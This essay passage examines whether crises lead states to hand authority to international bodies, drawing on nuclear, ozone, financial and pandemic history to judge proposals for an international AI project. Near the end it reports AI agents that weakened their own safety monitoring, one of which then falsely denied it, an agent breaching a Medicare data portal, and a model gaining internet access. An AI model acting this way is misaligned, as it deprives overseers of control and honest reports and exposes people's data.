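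The attacks on Iran may also make other governments warier of inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that thorough inspection in 1946 would have shown the Americans which Soviet sites to bomb. Iran had declared most of the bombed sites to the agency. Israel and the United States had their own intelligence and might have found them anyway, but a government deciding whether to declare a secret plant or data centre will probably remember that declared sites were bombed.

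### A weak body or a growing one?

Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea and Iran all had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and all hid nuclear work from inspectors. Foreign intelligence, opposition groups or a war exposed much of it. This record suggests that although honest governments welcome the agency's inspections, a government determined to hide nuclear work can evade them.

The IAEA's defenders point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026, and North Korea is the only one that built them after accepting comprehensive safeguards. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and later opened its records to inspectors. The agency's inspection rights have also grown, from covering a few imported reactors to allowing short-notice visits in most of the world.

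It is hard to tell how much of this restraint inspection caused. American protection made bombs less necessary for West Germany and Japan, American pressure stopped programmes in Taiwan and South Korea, and many signatories had never wanted a bomb. Inspection probably restrained undecided governments most. They could not quietly divert fuel from a declared plant, so they would have had to build a separate secret supply, which would have been slow and might have been discovered.

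*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar agency for advanced AI, and only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the best chips. Belfield notes that the nuclear system took decades to establish and expects a similarly long path for AI. The time required is one difficulty with the comparison, and the standard of success is another. A world with nine nuclear-armed states is a respectable result for the IAEA, but an exclusive AI project would fail if even one rival trained models above the limit.

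### The IAEA and the six powers

The agency has no exclusive right to any nuclear activity. It may own plants, but the NPT confirms every treaty member's right to develop nuclear energy for itself.

Neither the Statute nor the NPT binds states that have not joined it. Supplier countries have tried to constrain these states by restricting exports, much as the AI proposals would withhold chips. The suppliers formed a group after India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and in 1992 they made comprehensive safeguards a condition of major nuclear sales. In 2008, under American pressure, they exempted India from that condition. Export controls slow down states outside the treaties, but only for as long as the main suppliers are willing to maintain them.

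The IAEA's Board of Governors can outvote a great power, as it outvoted Russia and China over Iran, but it has no authority over the weapons of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those states still decide which of their plants inspectors may see.

Inspection is the closest thing the IAEA has to a power over governments. Once a comprehensive safeguards agreement is in force, the government is legally required to accept each routine inspection. For a special inspection, the agency must first seek the government's agreement, but the Board can declare access essential and urgent. If the government still refuses, as North Korea did, inspectors cannot force their way in.

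The agency can enforce its findings only by withdrawing its help or reporting to the Security Council.

Leaving is legally easy. A state can leave the agency by written notice. It can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and its comprehensive agreement then lapses. In November 2026 members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal from the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

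## Whether crises cause states to give up authority

The League, the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions, the Coal and Steel Community and the IAEA all followed a war, a depression or the invention of the atomic bomb. This doesn't show that the shocks made states give up authority, because the list leaves out every shock after which governments founded nothing. Five strong institutions would be a perfect record after five disasters but a poor one after a hundred, and the list would look the same in both cases.

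The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, more than the First World War, yet governments gave no international body power over quarantines or borders. The League of Nations' health organisation, founded a few years later, collected statistics and gave advice.

The list also leaves out authority that states gave up in calmer times. The World Trade Organization opened in 1995 after more than seven years of ordinary trade talks. Under its rules, a judgment against a member stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The United States accepted this and lost many cases, but since 2019 it has disabled the appeals body by blocking new appointments. An organisation for international railway law rose from 0.04 to 0.54 on Hooghe and colleagues' pooling scale between 1950 and 2010, without a well-known disaster to prompt the change.

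A shock may not explain a transfer of authority, even when both involve the same organisation. After the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled its oil off Cornwall in 1967, governments gave the International Maritime Organization the job of setting standards against marine pollution. Members lost some control later, through the organisation's 1972 rule on silent ratification. According to Hooghe and colleagues, governments adopted that rule because the membership had grown and it had become hard to collect ratifications from two-thirds of members, not because of the spill.

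### Junctures and windows

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period in which the usual limits on governments loosen and they make choices that are hard to reverse later. The idea explains why an arrangement made in 1945 might survive for decades. It has some support from Hooghe and colleagues, who find that organisations with a lot of pooling mostly had it from the start, and that their scores barely changed afterwards. But the idea does little to predict which choice governments will make. They can use a juncture to build up their own laboratories and armies as easily as to found an international body.

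John Kingdon studied how issues reach the top of the American government's agenda. In his theory of policy windows, major change needs three things at once: a problem nobody can deny, a workable solution that experts have already prepared, and favourable politics. Someone also has to be ready to push the solution before the window closes. The Option Space, a newsletter that has applied the theory to AI "warning shots", adds conditions for international agreements, such as harm that crosses borders, a clear cause and an existing institution that can convene governments.

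Both lists are sensible, but after a failure it is easy to decide that the politics must have been unfavourable. The newsletter's conditions also come from the same few cases they are used to explain. Kingdon had one government in mind, whereas an international body needs the policy window to be open in several countries at once.

| Shock | Main international response | Time taken | What members can no longer refuse |
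|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Safety reviews by invitation | About three years | Nothing |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | Just over two years | Cuts in listed chemicals, and faster cuts if enough members vote for them |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | Five months | Warning other states of an accident |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Board; more money for the IMF | Seven months | Nothing |
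| Fukushima, 2011 | Action plan on nuclear safety | Six months | Nothing |
| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Over five years, and not yet open for signature | Nothing so far |

### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes, and the accident set back the American nuclear industry for decades. The United States reformed its own regulator, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its plants. Abroad, the IAEA revised its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending review teams to countries that asked for them. Governments signed no treaty, and The Option Space argues that they saw the accident as an American problem with American solutions.

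The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread fallout as far as Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated two conventions through the IAEA. The Soviet Union was a member of the agency, which had experts whom both blocs trusted and voluntary guidelines on the subjects of both conventions to start from. According to The Option Space, the talks would probably have taken years without the agency.

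The two conventions adopted after the Chernobyl accident require little of states. Under the first, a government must promptly warn others of an accident that may send radiation across a border, though it may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The second sets out how a state can request help, but other states may decline. Neither lets anyone inspect a reactor for safety or order it to close. The undamaged reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last ran until December 2000.

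Stuart Russell used Chernobyl as his example of a disaster large enough to make world leaders act on AI. Leaders acted quickly after Chernobyl, but they kept control of their countries' reactors.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. By then the IAEA had more experience and more treaties to build on, but the result was a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the main treaty on nuclear safety to require improvements to older reactors as well as new ones. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. The problem was clear, but governments with many old reactors did not want to pay for the improvements.

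### The ozone hole

Of these cases, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 best supports the view that crises lead states to give up authority. In 1974 two chemists warned that common refrigerants and spray propellants could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Twenty-eight months later governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether.

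The protocol also took some authority away from individual states. Members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision binds every member without ratification. In practice members have always sought consensus, but this is still the closest existing rule to one that would let an AI body lower a computing threshold over a member's objection. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with states that have not joined.

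It is less certain how much of this the hole explains. Governments had signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer two months before scientists published their discovery of the hole. When they signed the protocol, researchers had not yet established that the chemicals caused the hole, so the case fits badly with the idea that states need a clear cause before they act. The economics had also changed. The Option Space notes that DuPont, a leading producer, had developed profitable substitutes and switched to supporting regulation, and that the Reagan administration, which usually opposed regulation, backed a strong treaty. By then the United States had little to lose from a ban. Members gave up a group of chemicals they could replace, and no government thought its security depended on them.

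### The financial crisis of 2008

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, leaders of the largest economies met within two months. In April 2009 they promised to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion and set up a Financial Stability Board to coordinate the regulation of banks. The board works by consensus, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. In 2010, IMF members agreed to give emerging economies more votes in the fund, but the US Congress did not approve the reform until the end of 2015.

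Europe went much further when the banking crisis became a crisis of government debt. Members of the euro area gave the European Central Bank direct supervision of their largest banks, and since November 2014 it has been able to inspect them, fine them and withdraw their licences. These governments shared a currency, so one country's bank failures could badly damage the others, and they already had a common central bank that could take on the supervision.

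Anders, Braun and Libman (2025), in *Crises, Adaptation, and Resilience*, review research on how regional organisations respond to crises. They report that most of the EU's recent crises strengthened its supranational institutions, even in areas close to the core of state power. They find no general pattern in other regions. Among the former Soviet republics, the economic crisis of 1998 ended early attempts at regional cooperation, while the crisis of 2008 led to more ambitious ones.

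### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, was founded in 1948, long before COVID-19 reached every country. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, a toll comparable to the First World War's. In December 2021, the World Health Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, decided to negotiate a treaty. It adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, two years after the WHO declared the emergency over.

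The text, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), protects states' sovereignty. Article 22 denies the WHO's staff "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. It also bars them from requiring a state to ban or accept travellers, make vaccination compulsory or impose lockdowns. A committee to encourage compliance must be "non-punitive", and disputes go to arbitration only if both sides consent. During a pandemic, each government must "consider" setting aside some of the vaccines and drugs it buys for countries in need. A party can leave on a year's notice once it has belonged for two years.

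The clause on travellers may be partly a response to an earlier outbreak. *International authority and the emergency problematique* describes how the WHO warned against travel to affected regions during the SARS epidemic of 2002–03 without prior authorisation. The article argues that organisations often seize such powers in emergencies and that the powers tend to last. That was partly true of SARS, because in 2005 members gave the WHO's head a formal right to issue recommendations in an emergency. But they kept the recommendations non-binding, and twenty years later they wrote a clause to make sure nobody could read the new treaty differently.

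Even this modest treaty has not entered into force. It needs sixty ratifications and has none, because no state can sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on how countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return. WHO (2025) told negotiators to have the annex ready for the Assembly of May 2026, but they missed that date.

Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African governments insist that access to pathogens and a share of the resulting products go together. Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged the view that companies may obtain the genetic sequences anyway, but replied that countries share faster when they "can see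 what comes back".

The sense of urgency has gone. After a round of talks on the pandemic agreement's PABS annex ended without consensus in September 2026, some delegations said there was no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The same month, one of the agreement's original architects warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

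The pandemic did change one set of binding rules, the International Health Regulations, which apply to every member that does not object in time. The Assembly amended them in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected them. Here too, governments were faster to amend an existing instrument than to write a new one.

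### Authority on average

Averaging over many organisations avoids some of the problems of picking cases. Hooghe and colleagues followed 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010.

| | 1975 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delegation | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Average pooling | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

After 1992, delegation rose by about as much as it would if an organisation replaced occasional arbitration between states with a permanent court that hears cases from private parties and can authorise retaliation. No world war preceded the rise, and delegation hardly changed between 1975 and 1992, a period that included an oil shock, the Latin American debt crisis and the Chernobyl disaster.

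The collapse of the Soviet bloc was as large a shock as many wars, but it led governments to cooperate more by ending a rivalry and making them less afraid of one another. This is nearly the opposite of a catastrophe frightening them into agreement. The averages have their own selection problem because they leave out organisations that ceased to exist before 2010. They also don't show whether a shock raised the authority of a particular body.

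One statistical study comes closer to testing the causal claim. *The Short and Long(er) of It* (2020) examines how the structure and range of tasks of thirty regional economic organisations changed after economic crises over four decades. They stagnated at first, which the study attributes to protectionism, nationalist feeling and political instability, and then grew later. If political shocks have the same effect, the months just after a disaster are a poor time to ask for authority, whereas the argument for an exclusive AI project relies on the disaster still being frightening. But recessions make governments short of money and protective of jobs, and a technological disaster might not. The study also measures how developed an institution is, which is broader than its power over members.

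### Leaving

Later governments can take back authority that states hand over in a crisis by leaving the organisation. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, analysed 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. Their data have over 160,000 entries, one for each member of each organisation in each year, so on average about one membership in 860 ended per year. Holding other factors at their averages, they found exit more than twice as likely where a majority could take binding decisions. They also reported that going from no delegation to full delegation made exit almost four times as likely, although their coefficient implies a little under three times.

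These risks are small for one country in one year, but they add up. At the average rate, a project with nine founders, as in MacAskill's design, would have about a one-in-five chance of losing at least one within twenty years. At double that rate, the chance would be about one in three. These estimates assume that the founders decide independently, which they probably would not. The same study found that when an organisation's largest economy had left the year before, the odds of another member leaving were about twenty times higher. Authority also increased withdrawals more among democracies than among autocracies, perhaps because voters can punish a government for decisions it could not block.

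In January 2025 President Donald Trump gave notice that the United States, the WHO's largest funder, would leave the organisation, citing its handling of COVID-19 among his reasons. Argentina announced a couple of weeks later that it would leave too. The encyclopedia article *WHO Pandemic Agreement* records that the United States did not take part in the vote that May on the treaty, which the pandemic had led most governments to negotiate. The US withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, and that month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies, including the UN's climate convention. The country is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

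The United States kept its seat on the Security Council, where it has a veto, and its membership of the IMF, where it can block the biggest decisions. In the WHO and UNESCO it had one vote, like every other member. That fits the finding about pooling, though many of the 66 bodies had hardly any power over their members, and many of the administration's objections were to their policies.

Autocracies also leave international institutions. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, left ECOWAS in January 2025. The bloc had imposed sanctions on them over their coups and had threatened to use force in Niger.

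### What a shock can speed up

There is still good reason to expect a crisis to produce some agreement. After Chernobyl, states turned voluntary guidelines into binding conventions in five months, when treaties of that kind often take years. The Security Council acted even faster on terrorist financing after September 2001. In both cases, an institution with the right members already existed and much of the text had already been written. Smaller shocks can lead to preparations that help after larger ones. The institute set up by the American nuclear industry in 1979 became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl. On this view, it makes sense for people who worry about AI to draft treaties and build inspectorates now, even if governments ignore them until something goes wrong.

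The argument is persuasive about how quickly states reach agreement after a crisis, but much weaker about how much authority they will hand over. The quick agreements mostly set duties that governments were willing to accept once they had thought about them. A duty to warn neighbouring states, for example, is a very small burden unless a state has something to hide. The ozone rules required more, but they came after substitutes had made the sacrifice small. The closest test of a transfer as large as an exclusive project would require is still the Baruch Plan, which met Kingdon's first two conditions, an undeniable problem and a prepared solution, but not the third.

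## Whether AI would be an exception

Advanced AI might act against the government that built it, a danger that atomic bombs did not pose in the 1940s, when governments that had them only had to fear other countries' bombs. This gives governments a reason to accept limits on AI that they refused to accept on the bomb.

### Why governments might give up more

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects that people would lose control of a superintelligence made this way, whichever country built it. A state that believed this would see no advantage in building one first.

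*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's researchers, cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In the survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. MIRI thinks a 10% chance should be enough to make governments stop.

A danger to everyone might be enough to bring about a joint halt. A government that stopped alone would still face most of the danger, because others would carry on, and it would also fall behind. MIRI estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Such a danger therefore makes a shared limit more attractive than it was in 1946, but each side would still have to trust the other or be able to check its compliance.

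The closeness of the AI race could make states more willing to share control. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that states accept more international control over a technology when they don't know who will win the race for it. In 1946 everybody knew the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China are much closer in AI. But the gap could widen before a disaster happens, and a government with a clear lead would have more to lose from sharing control.

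AI also depends on a very narrow supply chain. By Belfield's count, many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. A few governments could therefore deny these chips to countries that refused to join a project. This would provide much of the second power on the list of six, a ban that reaches outsiders. It would do less to restrain the United States, which controls the supply chain together with its allies. Belfield doubts that the allies could withhold their share and start their own project, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection.

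Emery-Xu and colleagues see another advantage in what they call an "International Monopoly". Inspectors would only have to find a large data centre that should not exist, as with uranium mines under the 1946 plan, and would not have to work out what each training run was for. They add that a project with enough pooled resources might get so far ahead that nobody would try to compete, which would reduce the need for coercion. However, building such a lead would take far more than six months.

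Governments that expect to lose their independence anyway might also accept joint control more readily than most past governments did. A state convinced that a rival would soon have AI capable of dominating its economy and armed forces would lose little by sharing control, because it would already expect to lose the sovereignty it was giving up. France made a similar choice in 1950, when it exchanged controls on the Ruhr that it could not have kept for a share in a common authority. This argument works well for countries that are behind. The leading country would expect its power to grow, so it would have the same motive only if it feared its own AI systems.

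### What Intelsat shows

An exclusive project might not need every country's agreement. The main precedent for starting with a small group is Intelsat, whose first members were the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Governments began signing its founding treaty in Washington on 20 August 1964 (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966).

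The United States could have built the satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the American government chose a shared system before consulting any partner. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let others build them. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated the best terms they could get.

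Votes depended on use of the network. The United States began with about 60% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. It could take routine decisions alone, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans had to win over at least one European member. On some of these questions, including the budget and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if 60 days passed without agreement, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

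To get these terms quickly, the United States had promised to renegotiate them later. The new agreements, which took effect in February 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40% and transferred management of the network from an American company to Intelsat itself by 1979.

This is good evidence that a country with a commanding lead will sometimes share control of a valuable technology and later accept the loss of its majority, even when no disaster forces it to. But the United States was sharing commercial telephone and television links, and armed forces had their own satellite systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, and its early rules barred members from setting up their own regional systems. But those rules did not bind non-members, and the Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971. From 1973, members also had a procedure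 for setting up separate systems.

Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites. It also points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which should give them better terms. That seems right about the terms when a project is founded. But the later dilution of American control over satellites seems less likely to be repeated with AGI, because satellites were becoming an ordinary business by 1973, whereas control of an AGI project might be worth more each year.

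### Why AI might be harder than the atom

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private companies, is hard to detect and is changing quickly, and that experts disagree about its risks. They usually make these points to argue that nuclear institutions would not suit AI. Nearly all of these differences also suggest that states would find an exclusive AI project harder to accept than the Baruch Plan, so rejecting the comparison with 1946 does not by itself improve the outlook. Hatz defends such comparisons partly because it is useful to find out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

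The leading AI laboratories are privately owned, whereas the American government owned the bomb plants it was offering to hand over in 1946. To hand over the laboratories, the government would first have to buy them, which Belfield expects would cost trillions of dollars, or seize them, which would meet fierce legal and political resistance. It would also risk a stock market crash, because the technology sector makes up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

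Emery-Xu and colleagues think private ownership could make regulation easier, because governments can fine companies but not one another. The Coal and Steel Community's record supports this, since its officials successfully fined steelmakers while governments ignored the rules. But regulating companies is a much smaller step than replacing them with a single project. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect governments to take a larger part in AI as they realise how much power it offers, and the advantage of private ownership would then shrink.

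The more widely a country uses AI in its economy, the more it gives up by accepting a ban. If ordinary businesses need the same chips as dangerous training runs, countries will resist losing access to them. MIRI's proposal would reduce the loss by letting people keep using existing models. But they would still lose the medicines, tools and income that better general models might have produced, possibly for decades.

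Verification is hard even if nobody hides a data center, because a cluster too small to be monitored could eventually train a model as capable as those a treaty bans. MIRI's draft would allow anyone to run up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Each H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the draft's ban starts. But MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. After four years at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 18 days.

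MIRI's researchers would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient, though they admit they dislike the idea. They believe at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would rely on interviews, intelligence agencies and protected whistleblowers to learn what those people were doing. Inspectors can't measure ideas the way they measure uranium, so a ban on research would probably be the weakest part of the system.

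Extra nuclear warheads also became much less valuable once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, so the two countries could agree to cut their numbers. Advances in AI may never lose their value in this way. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one hopeful possibility, in which researchers learn to make a certain class of systems safe and governments see little benefit in building anything outside it. If instead each advance continues to bring a military or economic advantage, governments will always be tempted to break an agreement.

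The history of arms control gives little reason to expect major powers to accept verified limits on AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted such limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not qualify, because the great powers had nuclear weapons as a substitute and the treaty contained no inspections. The Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. In the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which did not work well at the time. The United States withdrew from that agreement when the defences began to look practical.

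Finally, governments might not agree on what had happened in an AI disaster. Nobody disputed that a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl. After an AI disaster, governments could argue over whether the system had acted on its own, a criminal or hostile state had misused it, or its developer had been careless. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). If the company that built the agents was unsure why they had done this, rival governments could easily choose the explanations that suited them.

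### What recent proposals would take, and from whom

MIRI's draft agreement would require more of the United States and China than the UN Charter does. Both would give up all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, apart from exceptions that both accepted. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could begin in any member country, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would each have to approve it in writing. Each country could therefore block the other's runs in this range.

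The two governments would keep much more control over enforcement. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement and could act only if both agreed. Both would have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site and any finding that a violation had occurred, so either could block inspections of its own sites. The council might invite other countries to join, but until it did, those countries would have to obey limits they had no vote on.

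Article XII of the draft offers a way around the veto. A member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre, and the other members promise not to retaliate. This might work against a small country, but against the United States or China it would depend on a nuclear-armed government keeping that promise while under attack. MIRI's researchers accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

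Belfield prefers a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and leading AI companies. Its members would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Allies and companies would probably have no vote. The American government would inform or consult them and then decide, and their main leverage would be the threat to leave. The partnership might become exclusive without a legal ban if chipmakers sold it their best chips first, and eventually sold them to no one else. China would stay outside because of the risk of espionage. Belfield ranks this design above a private or purely national project for safety and legitimacy, but below both for feasibility.

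*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that countries unable to keep up with the United States and China alone build leading models together. It projects that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and the computers for it over $20 billion. Members would pool their computing power, researchers and data, and the founders would set the voting rules. The partnership would not ban anyone else from developing AI, and one of its stated purposes is to protect its members' sovereignty. If it succeeded, an exclusive project would need the agreement of one more advanced developer.

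Some advocates of central control would instead copy the Coal and Steel Community. An independent executive would run most of the world's AI computing, and a minority of member states could vote to switch off machines they considered dangerous. On paper, this proposal comes closest to passing the six powers test. It would also require the United States and China to give up more control over AI than six European neighbours gave up over coal and steel, even though both expect their security to depend on AI.

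| Design | United States | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement led by the US and China | Gives up large runs; lets China refuse medium-sized ones; can block enforcement against itself | The same, with the roles reversed | Accept the limits without a vote unless invited onto the council |
| American-led allied partnership | Consults allies and keeps the final decision | Excluded, without the best chips | Allies contribute money and expertise and can leave |
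| Middle-power partnership | Gives up nothing | Gives up nothing | Members pool resources under rules they choose |
| Independent executive on the Coal and Steel model | Gives up control of most advanced computing | The same | The same, but gain a say over the great powers |

A project in which one state holds most of the votes takes little authority from that state and a great deal from the other members. In MacAskill's design, for example, the partners would promise not to train large models of their own but could never pass anything that the United States opposed. The American government would find such a project easier to accept than an independent executive, mainly because it would give up much less authority. The Security Council's founders secured the great powers' membership in the same way, by giving them vetoes.

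### What governments have done so far

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one of them, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The headline suggests that Australia responded by planning stricter rules of its own, which would not transfer any authority to an international body.

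Some of the fastest restrictions came from the companies. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and decided for itself when to resume.

After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The agreement could be valuable in an emergency, as the duty to warn neighbours was after Chernobyl, but it does not let either country inspect or overrule the other.

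Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if it had been in writing, each government would have judged its own compliance, just as each League member decided for itself whether a state had broken the Covenant.

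Both countries have meanwhile tightened their national controls. China proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies in October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The American rule shows that a government can use the chip supply chain to constrain a rival. But the United States is doing this for its own purposes, and an international project would have to persuade it to share that power.

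Britain has made the broadest proposal. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Whether states would hand over real authority under the compact depends on who carries out the independent checks. States would do so if they gave international inspectors a right to enter laboratories, but checks by auditors whom each government chose would leave control where it is now.

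None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so the cautious response to them is weak evidence of what governments would do after one. The clearest transfer of authority over AI so far came without a disaster. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand information from developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and can fine them. The member states gave these powers to an existing institution and excluded military and national security uses from the law.
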